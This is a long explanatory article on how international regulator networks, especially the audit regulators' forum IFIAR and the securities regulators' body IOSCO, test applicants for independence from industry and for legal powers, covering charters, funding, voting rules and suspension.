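# Independence from industry as a condition of membership in regulator networks

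## Why would a network of regulators require its members to be independent of industry?

A regulator network is a standing international body, usually not founded on a treaty, whose members are national authorities rather than states. Bank supervisors have the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, securities regulators have the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), and competition authorities have the International Competition Network. The regulators that oversee auditors, the accountants who check companies' published accounts, have the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR). The "Independent" in its name refers to a condition of entry, that a regulator must be independent of the audit profession. An independence condition is a rule that a regulator can join or remain in a network only if it is independent of the industry it oversees. Government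 institutes that test advanced AI systems have had a network since 2024, and they could adopt the same rule.

An article on E-International Relations reports that the number of regulator networks grew from 25 to 141 over three decades, and the OECD's *The contribution of trans-governmental networks of regulators to international regulatory co-operation* draws on information about 144. The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier, in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), traces them to the lack of a more formal alternative. Governments tried to set up a global competition regime in 1947 and again later, but failed each time. Banking and securities law stayed national while banks and investors crossed borders, so national regulators began to meet, swap ideas and negotiate common standards.

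### What members gain, and what a network cannot do

Membership gives a regulator information that it could not easily get alone. According to IFIAR's timeline, its members approved a memorandum in 2015 that lets them exchange confidential material on inspections, investigations and enforcement. Members also share methods through IFIAR, which runs a yearly workshop on how to inspect audit firms, publishes an annual survey of inspection findings, and keeps a working group for dealing with the six largest global audit networks. Membership also improves a regulator's standing, because a young agency in a small country can tell its minister and the firms it inspects that established regulators treat it as a peer.

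A network of regulators has very little power over anyone. Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004), the best-known case for these networks, describes the power inside them as "soft", meaning that officials inform, persuade and socialise one another but have the legal authority to act only at home. Verdier drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same fact. In a summary for the law blog Opinio Juris (2009), he argued that regulators answer to their own legislatures and domestic interests, so they will drop an agreed standard when pressure at home is strong enough, and the network can neither monitor nor punish them. His main example is the Basel Committee's rules on how much capital banks must hold. The rules raised capital levels in the early 1990s, but banks then gradually won looser implementation from their national regulators, and the Committee could do almost nothing about it. *Response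 to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) defends networks against this standard as unfair, since treaties and courts fail as well and coordination is worth having for its own sake, but it does not claim that a network can compel its members.

A network does control whom it admits. Slaughter thought networks could influence regulators more effectively through admission than through expulsion, because officials from different countries are reluctant to censure one another, while a regulator that wants the status of membership has a reason to reform before joining. She was describing what networks could do, and she conceded that she could not systematically support her claims about their impact.

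### Capture, and two meanings of independence

An independence condition guards against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The idea predates the term. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would increasingly come round to the railroads' view as it got older. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) points out that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railroads controlled their regulator.

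Carpenter and Moss count regulation as captured only when it moves repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To establish capture, an investigator needs a defensible account of what the public interest was, evidence that policy shifted away from it, and proof that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of that shift. Showing that the industry benefits from a rule is not enough. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new regulator, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but does not eliminate it. They suspect that weak capture is common and that observers diagnose capture far too readily.

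A membership committee could not prove that industry has captured a foreign agency, and it does not need to. It can ask about the circumstances that make capture easy: who appoints the board, who funds the agency, and whether the inspectors still work for the firms they inspect. An independence condition is therefore a precaution, like the rule that a judge may not hear a relative's case, which applies without proof that the judge would be unfair.

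The answers to such questions describe formal independence, meaning independence as written in law, charter, funding rules and appointment rules. Independence in practice is how far a body decides without influence from those it oversees. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) assesses this by how often people move between the regulator and the firms, how often the two sides are in contact, whether the budget is adequate, and what professional work board members do. It concludes that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. This is awkward for any network, because an applicant can document its statutes more easily than its habits.

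### How American auditors lost the right to police themselves

Auditing shows the kind of oversight the condition is meant to exclude. A listed company pays the firm that audits it, but the audit is for the benefit of investors, so someone has to check that the auditor has not been lenient with its client. In the United States, the profession largely did this checking itself until 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission had legal authority over listed companies' accounts, but the accountants' association wrote the auditing standards, and the big firms reviewed one another's quality controls. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, oversaw the arrangement.

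In December 2001 Enron, an energy trading company that had kept large debts off its balance sheet, filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling Enron consulting services, and Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as the Securities and Exchange Commission's inquiry began. WorldCom, another Andersen client, collapsed the following July. Within days Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an outside body, to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. To keep the board independent of the profession, Congress allowed only two of its five members to be current or former certified public accountants and barred all members from sharing in an audit firm's profits. Most of the board's money comes from a levy on listed companies, so audit firms do not control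 its funding.

How much of the Enron fraud an outside inspector would have caught is debatable. Under the old system the industry regulated itself, so "capture" is not quite the right word, since it implies a separate regulator for the industry to win over. Still, the American change was part of a wider move towards outside oversight. In 2006, audit regulators from 18 jurisdictions met in Paris and founded IFIAR, which now has 57 members.

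### Independent of whom, and able to do what?

People who call a regulator "independent" may mean independent of industry or independent of the government of the day. They often confuse both with a regulator's legal power to do its job, which is a separate matter. Networks differ in which of these three they test for.

IFIAR requires its members to be independent of the audit profession, the industry they regulate. The clearest example of a condition about independence from government is outside economic regulation, in the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions, which grades public human-rights bodies largely on their freedom from the governments they criticise. Under IOSCO's information-sharing memorandum, a securities regulator must show that it has the legal power to obtain information and pass it abroad in enforcement cases. A regulator could have all those powers and still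 have a board full of stockbrokers. Similarly, a department inside a ministry may take orders from its minister and still be independent of the firms it inspects.

Independence from politicians and independence from industry can conflict when it comes to funding. The index of formal independence that Gilardi and Maggetti describe measures distance from politicians, and it takes account of whether a regulator's budget comes from the government or from another source, such as fees on the regulated firms. Fees free the regulator from the treasury but may make it dependent on the firms, which is why IFIAR's *Core Principles for Independent Audit Regulators* call for funding that is secure and free from auditors' influence. A levy on the companies that auditors audit, as in the American law, is one way to avoid both problems, though not every industry has such a third party to charge.

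Those Principles cover all three matters, calling for independence from the regulated, freedom from political interference, and powers to inspect and punish. But IFIAR does not make membership depend on carrying them out, so membership is weaker evidence of a body's freedom from politicians than a reader of the Principles might suppose. Research findings about independence from politicians also do not necessarily hold for independence from industry, or vice versa. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, for instance, names regulated industries among the actors from which an agency can be independent but studies only independence from politicians.

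### Four reasons for a condition, and their price

Confidentiality is the most practical reason. The same few firm networks audit companies all over the world, so when an inspector in one country finds a weakness in a firm's methods, inspectors elsewhere want to know about it. If an accountants' association held a country's seat, the finding could reach the firm concerned or its competitors. Regulators who expected that would stop sharing anything useful. IFIAR's 2013 charter went further and let the chair close parts of a meeting even to observers and associates, the second-tier participants, when members discussed confidential supervisory matters.

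Yet requiring independence is an imprecise way to protect confidential information. A body with no tie to industry can still have staff who leak or be subject to a freedom-of-information law that forces disclosure. The insurance supervisors' *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation and Information Exchange* (IAIS, 2025) addresses confidentiality directly, with provisions on professional secrecy and on passing information onwards. IFIAR does not rely on its entry test either. Members that want to use its memorandum must pass a further assessment, and a 2024 copy of IFIAR's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Co-operation in the Exchange of Information* page listed only 22 signatories. Excluding a body can also deprive members of useful information, since it may hold inspection findings on a global firm's local affiliate that members will not see.

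The condition also keeps industry from taking part under a regulator's name. This matters more in a network than in a court, because a network works by persuasion and membership gives a chance to persuade. Members planning how to handle the largest audit firms do not want those firms' colleagues helping to draft the plan. Industry can still be heard openly. The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes technical requirements for medicines, includes drug-industry associations alongside drug regulators, and all the participants know who represents whom.

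A network that requires independence from industry risks losing expertise. Under IFIAR's Core Principles, inspection staff may not be practising auditors or work for an audit firm, but those who carry out reviews should have professional training and relevant experience in auditing, which people most obviously get at an audit firm. A very strict rule would leave a regulator independent but with no one able to read an audit file. The condition also doesn't prevent every form of industry influence. By Verdier's account, banking interests drove the second round of Basel capital rules through a committee made up of public supervisors.

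An investor in one country cannot judge the audit regulator in another, so membership of a network with an entry test might also serve as a rough mark of quality. Slaughter borrows a version of this argument from the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, in which a regulator must guard its reputation among its peers and outside observers trust it more because they know this. The mechanism is plausible, but if the test examines only statutes, membership shows only that a regulator's statute meets the standard. Membership can also become an outdated mark of quality when other members are too polite to withdraw it. And a competent regulator that is excluded because its law leaves a few accountants in charge of its board will look worse from outside than it is.

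Reformers can also use a membership condition at home. An official who wants the profession off the regulator's board can tell parliament that the country will stay out of the network until the law changes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has applied similar pressure in its bilateral agreements. Slaughter reports that when a foreign regulator lacked the powers needed to cooperate, the Commission generally asked it to obtain legislation. But a regulator cannot rewrite its own statute, so the argument has to persuade people who gain little from membership themselves. A finance minister, for example, may not much care whether audit inspectors can attend the network's workshops. A government that does care may still pass only the minimum that the network will accept and leave existing practices unchanged.

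The greatest drawback of an independence condition is its effect on the regulators it excludes. Those most likely to fail it are short of money and staff, depend on the profession for both, and have the most to learn from a week with experienced inspectors. Slaughter saw this problem in enforcement networks, where the countries with corrupt or ineffective governments are often those that "most need bolstering". She proposed a candidate tier, in which existing members would train and monitor those not yet ready.

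IFIAR has an associate tier for independent regulators that have the legal authority but have not yet put regular inspections in place or exercised their responsibility. The tier allows for inexperience but not for dependence on the profession. A country whose accountants still regulate themselves cannot join as a member or an associate, and can only receive the outreach that IFIAR offers to non-members interested in building independent oversight. This strictness is probably right for a network that exists to share confidential information about powerful firms. But if a network's main purpose is to teach weak regulators how to do the work, the same rule excludes the regulators it is meant to teach.

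## How does the audit regulators' forum decide that a regulator is independent?

IFIAR judges independence mainly by who sits on a regulator's governing body and whether auditors can influence the regulator's funding. The regulator must also have final responsibility for inspecting audit firms. These requirements take up less than a page of IFIAR's charter, and existing members have to interpret several of the key words themselves.

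After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, countries around the world set up audit regulators separate from the profession, according to *監査監督機関国際フォーラム（IFIAR）について* (2022), a set of slides from Japan's Financial Services Agency (金融庁). Japan created its own regulator in 2004. According to the same slides, these regulators were holding joint meetings before IFIAR existed, and they approved its creation at the fifth, in Paris in September 2006. Regulators from 22 countries came to the first plenary, the meeting of all members, in Tokyo in March 2007.

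By July 2022 IFIAR had members from 54 jurisdictions. India's regulator brought the number to 55, and the registrar of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, then brought it to 56. IFIAR admits members by jurisdiction rather than by state, so a free zone can belong alongside countries such as the United States. In June 2026 IFIAR welcomed Estonia's Auditing Activities Oversight Board, bringing the number to 57.

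IFIAR dates its current charter to 25 April 2022. An earlier version, the *Charter* (2013), sets out the indicators of independence, the voting rule and the grounds for suspension. In its current notes for applicants, IFIAR keeps both 2013 requirements, independence and responsibility for inspections, in nearly the same words. It has slightly widened the second requirement and changed who can become an associate.

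### The profession and the board

Under the 2013 charter, a regulator must be independent of the audit profession, which includes audit firms, professional bodies and entities associated with the profession. In many countries an institute of accountants, which is a professional body, trains, licenses and disciplines auditors. A regulator that is in effect a committee of that institute does not meet the requirement, even if no audit firm helps run it.

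The definition does not mention the companies whose accounts auditors check. Their finance directors may want lenient audits as much as auditors want to keep their clients. But because finance directors are outside the audit profession, a board on which they held a majority would still meet the definition.

The charter then gives two "indicators" of independence, a softer word than "condition". The list is open, so reviewers can also consider other facts. One indicator is that most members of the regulator's governing body are non-practitioners, with "an appropriate cooling off period for former auditors".

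A hypothetical regulator has a board of nine. Four members are partners in audit firms, and the other five are a judge, a pension-fund manager, a retired civil servant, an economist and a company lawyer. Non-practitioners hold five of the nine seats, so the board passes. Suppose the economist resigns and the government replaces her with someone who left an audit firm 18 months ago. If the appropriate cooling-off period is one year, the newcomer counts as a non-practitioner and the board still passes. If it is two years, practitioners hold five seats and the board fails, though the same nine people would pass six months later.

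The charter does not state how long the period should be, so reviewers have to decide what is appropriate, and they could decide differently for two applicants with identical boards. The American limit of two accountants on a board of five is stricter on this point, because it also counts accountants who left practice long ago.

A majority of seats also does not guarantee a majority at meetings. If two of the five outsiders in the invented case miss a meeting, the four auditors can outvote the three who came. The indicators do not cover appointments either, so an accountants' institute could nominate all five outsiders, choosing people it expected to be agreeable, and the board would still have a majority of outsiders. A reviewer could object, since the list of indicators is not exhaustive, but the charter does not require reviewers to ask who nominated the members. One clear merit of the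 majority rule, however, is that it leaves room for people who know how an audit works.

### When auditors pay for their own regulator

The charter's other indicator is funding "free of undue influence by the audit profession". IFIAR does not define "undue", but the wording seems to allow the profession to fund a regulator if doing so gives it no leverage over that regulator.

A regulator might cost 10 million euros a year to run and get 3 million of that from the country's largest audit firm. If a statute fixes the payment as a levy, the firm owes it whatever the inspectors find, and the regulator can sue for it. But a firm that pays voluntarily can cancel the payment after a harsh inspection report. Even if the firm never threatens to do this, the regulator will be aware that a harsh report could lose it almost a third of its budget.

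Under many arrangements, the regulator's income is only partly secure. A parliament may make the levy compulsory but leave the rate to yearly talks with the accountants' institute. Or the institute may collect the levy along with its own subscriptions and pass it on, which lets it delay payment. The charter gives reviewers no guidance on how secure the income has to be.

Replacing the profession's money can take years, as it has for the Public Interest Oversight Board, an IFIAR observer that supervises the bodies that write international auditing and ethics standards. In a report on IFIAR's April 2022 plenary, Taiwanese officials wrote that the board got 70 percent of its funding from the International Federation of Accountants, the profession's global body (黃, 黃 and colleagues, 2022, *出席「審計監理機關國際論壇」（IFIAR）2022 年會員大會視訊報告*). The board hoped to reduce this to 50 percent in the short term and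 eventually to zero. IFIAR had been giving it 6.15 million yen (about 46,000 euros) a year since 2020 and planned to give 10 million yen in 2023.

Observers do not have to pass IFIAR's entry test, so the board broke no rule. A national regulator that, like the board, got 70 percent of its funding from the profession would have had to persuade reviewers that this did not give the profession undue influence.

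### Who has to do the inspecting

Besides being independent, a member must have ultimate responsibility for a system of recurring inspections of firms that audit public interest entities, which are usually listed companies, banks and insurers. A body that only licenses auditors, or investigates only after a scandal, does not qualify.

The member does not have to carry out inspections itself. It can exercise its responsibility "through independent oversight", so an accountants' institute may send its own inspectors to audit firms as long as an independent body supervises the system and is responsible for it. IFIAR therefore requires the supervising body to be independent of the profession, but not the inspectors. In its current notes for applicants, IFIAR adds that a member's responsibility includes the regulatory measures that follow an inspection. A regulator that supervised inspections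 but let the profession decide how to respond to bad results would probably not meet this requirement today.

The entry test has no rule on staff. At the 2022 plenary, the Dutch representative said his agency, the Authority for the Financial Markets, recruits senior managers from the four largest audit firms for two years, after which they can return to their firms. 黃 and colleagues report that the scheme had been running for five or six years and that the representative thought it benefited the regulator, the managers and the firms.

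The regulator gains people who know from the inside how a large firm runs an audit, but a manager who expects to return to the firm in 18 months has a reason to avoid antagonizing it. Gilardi and Maggetti include movement between regulator and industry among their measures of independence in practice, so the scheme would count against the Dutch agency there. The scheme has no bearing on IFIAR's entry test, and the Netherlands has a seat on IFIAR's Board.

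### Associates, then and now

Both versions of the charter provide for associates, but for different reasons. In 2013 an associate was a regulator that met every requirement but could not afford the full dues. By 2022 the secretariat had found that some would-be members were independent of the profession but had not started inspecting audit firms, so they could not join or get IFIAR's help in time for it to be useful. As 黃 and colleagues explain, members amended the charter that April to admit these regulators as associates.

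| | Associate under the 2013 charter | Associate since April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant lacks | Money for the full dues | A working system of inspections |
| Must be independent of the profession | Yes | Yes |
| Longest stay | Two years | Two years, with a possible extension of two more |
| Dues | Less than the full amount | Normally 20 percent below the full amount |
| Vote | No | No |

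The change makes it easier for a new regulator to learn inspection from regulators that already do it. The time limit also puts some pressure on the new regulator's government, because an associate that has not begun inspecting after four years cannot remain one.

### A stricter standard that members need not meet

IFIAR's Core Principles fill several gaps in the entry test. They define independence as the ability to regulate and to "take and enforce decisions without external interference by those regulated". Under the version with 11 principles, practitioners should not control a regulator's governance, and its funding should be sufficient as well as secure. The entry test does not require sufficient funding, so an independent board could pass with a government budget that was free of auditors' influence but paid for only three inspectors.

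The Principles also bar inspectors from being on an audit firm's payroll or having any affiliation with a firm, and they bar professional bodies from controlling the arrangements that keep inspectors independent. Under the Principles, regulators should prohibit conflicts of interest among board members and staff. The ban on affiliation leaves open whether a Dutch manager who has the option of returning to a firm is still "affiliated" with it, a question that does not arise under the entry test.

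In 2022 members revised the Principles, adding three on enforcement for a total of 14. 黃 and colleagues note that the new version remained non-binding, and that IFIAR would not assess whether members complied. Most members who spoke supported this. One suggested that the next step might be to make the Principles compulsory, following IOSCO's example, and another wanted the Board to help members apply them.

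IFIAR argues that its 14 principles should stay voluntary because a regulator may need new legislation to comply and cannot pass it alone. The same is true of the entry test, yet IFIAR excludes any regulator whose statute gives auditors a majority on its board. That is why Hong Kong's reformers considered IFIAR's requirements when they rewrote their law. The stronger argument for keeping the principles voluntary is probably practical, since checking compliance with all 14 in 57 jurisdictions would take far more people than checking a board list and a funding rule.

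### Who reads the application, and who can block it

Under the 2013 charter the chair and vice-chair reviewed each application. They consulted an Advisory Council of up to seven members and then made a recommendation to the whole membership. In April 2017 IFIAR opened a permanent secretariat in Tokyo and set up its Board, which now has 16 members. By 2022 the secretariat was reviewing applications.

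The 2013 charter does not require reviewers to visit the applicant, interview its inspectors or ask local investors about it, though it does not rule out such checks. Reviewers may already know an applicant, because the chair and vice-chair had the job of monitoring potential members as they developed. But this made the same two officers responsible for finding, proposing and vetting new members. Officers who have spent two years encouraging a country to set up a regulator may find it hard to tell the country that the regulator's board has too few outsiders.

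Reviewers have turned some regulators away, as the creation of the new associate tier shows. Those regulators had not inspected firms, which is easy to verify. Independence takes more judgement to assess, and documents are a poor guide to it. The British and German regulators were both members when corporate collapses exposed weaknesses in their oversight.

After the review, members first try to decide by consensus, which the 2013 charter defines as unanimous support or the absence of any objection. If they cannot reach consensus, admission needs the consent of at least 90 percent of the members voting, so more than a tenth of the votes can block an applicant. That means six votes if all 57 members vote, and four if only 38 do, which is the two-thirds quorum. At the April 2026 plenary, which representatives of 50 jurisdictions attended, blocking would have taken six votes, because five against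 would have left exactly 90 percent in favour. Abstentions probably lower the number further, since at a plenary the charter counts only members "present and voting".

The high voting threshold makes sense because members discuss confidential findings, and each must be willing to do so in front of the newcomer. It also lets a small group keep out a regulator for reasons unrelated to auditing, such as a diplomatic quarrel. The charter does not require members to explain a vote against admission.

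### Suspension

Under the 2013 charter, a member that no longer meets the entry criteria may face suspension and possibly termination. The charter sets no date for re-examining members and does not require them to report changes to their law or board. If the government in the invented case appointed a fifth auditor to the board a year after the regulator joined, IFIAR would find out only if someone told it.

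The charter sets automatic consequences for failing to pay dues on time, but no such consequences for losing independence. When a member pays late, the next plenary receives a report, and the member loses its vote and its place in working groups until it pays what it owes.

The voting rule makes suspension harder still. The charter sets no specific majority for suspension, but it requires 90 percent for every decision other than elections when members cannot agree by consensus. If that rule applies to suspension, six of the 57 members could block the suspension of a member that had plainly stopped being independent. One of the six could be the member itself, since the charter does not bar members from voting on their own cases. The 90 percent rule also makes IFIAR cautious about admitting regulators, though less so than about removing them.

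### Auditors at the plenary

Auditors cannot be members, but they do attend meetings. The 2013 charter let the officers invite any outside organisation to all or part of a plenary after consulting the Advisory Council. IFIAR (2026) reported that the global chief executives of the six largest audit networks "once again" attended by invitation at the Paris plenary of April 2026, where they briefed members on audit quality and took questions on other subjects, including private-equity investment in audit firms. The six networks are BDO, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, Grant Thornton, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. At the 2022 plenary, a PricewaterhouseCoopers executive gave a keynote speech suggesting issues for audit regulators to consider, and a KPMG executive sat on a panel about company reporting on environmental and social matters.

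Regulators have good reason to meet the networks' global chief executives. Each network consists of legally separate national firms, and a national inspector can order changes only at the firm she inspects. The global chief executive is better placed to press for a change of method across the whole network. By 2022 more than half of IFIAR's members had joined a campaign to cut the share of inspected audits with at least one deficiency across all six networks by a quarter, from 32 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2023. 黃 and colleagues give the 2021 figure as 30 percent, above the 28 percent needed to stay on course. These figures cannot show how much of the fall came from meeting the executives.

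The meetings also let the firms put their case to regulators from dozens of countries at once. IFIAR's condition limits this influence but does not end it. The firms' executives cannot vote, and the chair can keep them out of confidential sessions. The rule still allows contact between auditors and their overseers, and a regulator that refused all such contact would struggle to carry out inspections.

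### A second assessment before members share files

To get access to other members' confidential files, an IFIAR member must also sign the information-sharing memorandum. The further assessment for signatories starts from a separate questionnaire. Of the 22 signatories that IFIAR lists, 21 signed on 4 April 2017, and Norway followed in June 2019.

The memorandum may not take effect between two regulators even if both have signed it. The list marks nine of the 22 signatories as parties from the European Union or the wider European Economic Area. These nine signed on the understanding that the memorandum takes effect between them and an outside regulator only if the European Commission has declared that regulator adequate under EU audit law. Of the 231 possible pairs of signatories, 117 join a European party to an outside one, so for about half of the pairs the memorandum depends on a decision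 by the Commission as well as on IFIAR's assessment. The nine include Britain and Gibraltar, which have since left the EU, but counting them as outsiders only reduces the number of such pairs to 105.

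## What does the securities regulators' screening test, and how is it run?

IOSCO's screening tests whether a securities regulator has the legal power to obtain information about trading, share it with regulators abroad and keep it confidential. Independence from industry is not one of the criteria.

A securities regulator must pass the screening test before it can sign IOSCO's multilateral memorandum of understanding, which signatories have used since 2002 to help one another with cross-border investigations. Applicants are normally IOSCO members already, so the test determines access to the memorandum rather than membership in IOSCO. However, IOSCO later restricted the voting rights of members that had not signed, according to Markets Media's *iosco tightens cross border cooperation*. The memorandum had 131 signatories in February 2026 (IOSCO, 2026).

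### Nine questions about powers

Applicants answer a questionnaire in an appendix to the memorandum, which IOSCO revised in May 2012 (IOSCO, 2012). For each of the nine questions, they must cite the law that gives them the power in question and enclose a copy.

In a hypothetical case, a Canadian regulator suspects that someone used inside information to buy shares in a Toronto mining company a few days before a takeover bid. The orders came through a broker in another country, on behalf of a company registered there. The questions are meant to establish whether that country's regulator could help.

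Under question 1, the applicant must be able to get records of the trade, including the client's name, the price, the amount, the time and the broker. It must also be able to trace the money through bank and brokerage accounts and find out who really owns or controls the company. Question 2 is about interviewing people, such as the company's director. IOSCO's guide for applicants, *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Co-operation*, allows a regulator to meet the standard even if it can take only voluntary statements, so a director could refuse to talk. For both questions, the power can belong to another public body, such as a bank supervisor, if the applicant can get the material through it.

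Question 3 covers the power to send all this to Canada. Question 4 lists the subjects on which the regulator must be able to help: insider dealing and other fraud, the issue and sale of securities, the conduct of brokers and funds, and the running of exchanges and clearing houses.

Question 5 requires applicants to show that they can help a foreign regulator "regardless of whether you have an independent interest in the matter". "Independent interest" here means the applicant's own stake in the case, though someone looking for an independence condition could misread it. In the example, the suspect may have broken no law in the broker's country, in which case the regulator there has nothing of its own to investigate. If its statute let it demand records only for its own investigations, it would have to refuse the Canadians' request. IOSCO therefore wants to know whether an applicant can help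 when nobody has breached domestic law, and even when the conduct would have been legal in the applicant's country.

Question 6 covers whether brokers, banks and companies must keep the relevant records and for how long; the norm is five years. Applicants must also disclose any bank-secrecy or blocking laws (question 7) and any limits on how a foreign regulator may use the material (question 8). The Canadians would need to be able to use the material in civil, administrative and criminal cases.

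Question 9, on confidentiality, comes closest to the audit regulators' reasons for requiring independence. An applicant must be able to protect foreign requests and any documents that come with them, and IOSCO asks it to describe the secrecy rules and penalties that apply to its chairman, board and staff. But applicants do not have to disclose who else employs these people. An applicant could meet the requirement even if a stockbroker on its board could read a Canadian request about a competitor, as long as the law forbade him to pass it on.

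### One application from start to finish

The head of the regulator signs the application and sends it to IOSCO's secretariat in Madrid. The secretariat checks only that the application is complete, with an answer to every question, a precise legal reference for each answer, the legal texts and a contact person. It then passes the application to one of seven verification teams, made up of officials from existing signatories who have experience in enforcement and in sharing information across borders.

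The team compares the applicant's answers with its laws. Under IOSCO's procedures, the team may verify only that the answers "accurately reflect the legal authority" of the applicant, so it has no mandate to ask how often the regulator uses its powers or whether it uses them against well-connected firms. IOSCO warns each applicant that the reviewers are not experts in its legislation. The team usually telephones or writes with questions, perhaps several times, and the process can take several months.

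The team then sends the applicant a draft of its report. The applicant can correct mistakes and dispute conclusions, and the team decides whether to amend the draft. The team must forward any of the applicant's comments it leaves out, along with the report, to the screening group, the larger body from which IOSCO forms the teams. The screening group meets three times a year. Before it recommends a refusal, it must tell the applicant in writing which provisions of the memorandum the applicant cannot meet, and hold a hearing if the applicant wants one.

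Three people make the decision: the chairs of IOSCO's Board, its Growth and Emerging Markets Committee and the monitoring group, which consists of all the signatories. They consult the chair of the applicant's regional committee and base their decision on the screening group's recommendation. Before refusing an applicant, they too must identify the missing powers and offer a hearing. The procedures set no voting rule for the three.

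A disappointed applicant can ask the IOSCO Board to review the decision. The Board, which has 35 member regulators, considers the request at its first meeting at least 30 days after the request and can confirm or replace the decision. The Board's chair is one of the three people who made the original decision. The memorandum lets the Board set the review procedure, so it does not require the chair to step aside.

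The rules on conflicts of interest are clearer for the earlier stages. If any member of a verification team has a conflict with the applicant, the secretariat gives the application to the next available team. Members of the screening group and the three chairs take no part in the discussion or the recommendation if they have a potential conflict. IOSCO also tries to balance each team by region, language, legal tradition and type of market. The conflict rules mainly cover a reviewer's relationship with the applicant. They do not require reviewers to declare ties to brokers or exchanges, though such ties matter less when the only question is what a statute permits.

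IOSCO's procedure gives applicants more protection than IFIAR's, which lets a small minority of members block a regulator without giving reasons. A securities regulator whose laws meet IOSCO's standard does not need other members' votes, and the three chairs cannot properly reject it without naming a power it lacks.

### What happens to a regulator that lacks a power

Successful applicants sign Appendix A of the memorandum, the public list of signatories. IOSCO keeps another list, attached to Appendix B, of members that lack one or more of the powers and have committed to seeking them. A regulator can apply for this list from the start if it knows its laws fall short, or accept a place on it after its application to sign is refused. It sends IOSCO a letter of commitment and can ask IOSCO not to publish its name.

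Before a regulator joins this list, it goes through the same review as any other applicant and learns exactly which law is in the way. An official who wants reform can then show the finance minister, for example, a letter from IOSCO saying that the regulator cannot sign because one article of the banking law stops it from obtaining account records. This is easier to act on than a general request to cooperate more with foreign regulators. The minister can see how small the change is, and opponents have to defend that particular article. IOSCO itself suggests that regulators use the process this way.

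IOSCO lets each country decide how to close the gap. A legislature might give the regulator direct access to bank records or let it get them through the central bank. In a planning form for members preparing to sign, IOSCO asks for the expected dates of each step and whether the regulator needs technical help to amend its laws. Once the law has changed, the regulator reapplies with an updated answer on the missing power and confirms that its other answers are still accurate. South Korea and Uruguay moved from Appendix B to Appendix A in this way, according to A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight*.

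The 2012 procedures set no limit on how long a regulator can stay on the Appendix B list, so, unlike an IFIAR associate, it could in principle remain listed as committed to reform indefinitely. Being on the list may even help it get assistance from foreign regulators, because IOSCO notes that many regulators consider how cooperative a foreign authority is before deciding whether to help it.

### Monitoring and removal

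Signatories have to update their answers "as appropriate", and other members can read them on IOSCO's private website. There is no fixed date for a fresh review. Using the memorandum is probably the more effective check, because a regulator that asks for bank records and gets no reply knows that something is wrong and can take the matter to the monitoring group.

The group can act on a "demonstrated change" in a signatory's willingness or ability to meet the terms. Before entry, reviewers assess only ability, because they cannot tell from legal texts whether a regulator will be helpful. Once a regulator has signed, its conduct counts too. The word "change" is slightly awkward, since a regulator that never intended to help could argue that its willingness has not changed.

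The monitoring group can recommend that IOSCO give the signatory time to comply, conduct a full peer review, publish a notice of non-compliance, suspend the signatory or end its participation. The same three chairs decide after giving notice and a hearing, and a regulator they remove can ask the Board to review the decision. A signatory can also leave with 30 days' notice. A signatory that leaves or is removed must still protect the information it has already received.

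This system could detect some effects of capture. If a regulator protected a powerful local broker by ignoring foreign requests about it, the regulator would appear unwilling to cooperate, and the other signatories could act without proving its motive. But if it protected the broker only from domestic investors, foreign regulators might never notice.

### The enhanced memorandum

By 2010 IOSCO thought its standard needed to catch up with changes in markets and technology, and it asked the screening group to develop a stronger one. The result was the *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016). IOSCO approved it in March 2017, according to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page by Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC).

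The enhanced memorandum adds five main powers. Signatories must be able to obtain and share audit working papers, compel people to attend interviews, help with freezing assets, and obtain existing internet and telephone records. According to IOSCO's guide of the same title, however, a witness must turn up but need not answer, and a regulator that cannot freeze assets for a foreign regulator can meet the requirement by explaining how to seek a freeze under local law. The internet and telephone records identify subscribers and show when they communicated, but not what they said. The exception is recordings kept by firms that the regulator supervises, which include the conversations.

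The power to obtain audit papers overlaps with the work of IFIAR's members. A securities regulator must be able to get them directly from an auditor, even if it supervises neither the auditor nor the company. It can therefore obtain evidence about an audit without being an audit regulator or meeting IFIAR's test of independence from auditors.

IOSCO lists signatories with all the added powers on Appendix A.1 and those without the telephone and internet powers on Appendix A.2. It can move a regulator from A.1 to A.2 if the regulator loses those powers, which is a milder penalty than removal. There is no list of regulators that have only committed to reform. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* reports that Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 existing signatories in May 2025. IOSCO eventually wants every signatory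 of the original memorandum to sign the enhanced one.

Some applicants can use a power only through a court, prosecutor or ministry. IOSCO requires them to show that the other body will act quickly and confidentially, without judging the merits of the foreign investigation. This is the closest the screening comes to examining who can interfere with a regulator's work, but it covers only foreign requests. An applicant would have a problem under this rule if a minister could veto a foreign request because he disliked the investigation, but not if he could stop the regulator from investigating his friends at home.

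### Where IOSCO does deal with independence

IOSCO covers independence in a separate document, its *Objectives and Principles of Securities Regulation*. The second principle is that a regulator should be operationally independent and accountable in exercising its functions and powers. This means freedom from political and commercial interference, so it is broader than IFIAR's entry test. But IOSCO links the memorandum only to its principles on cooperation between regulators, and none of the nine questions covers independence.

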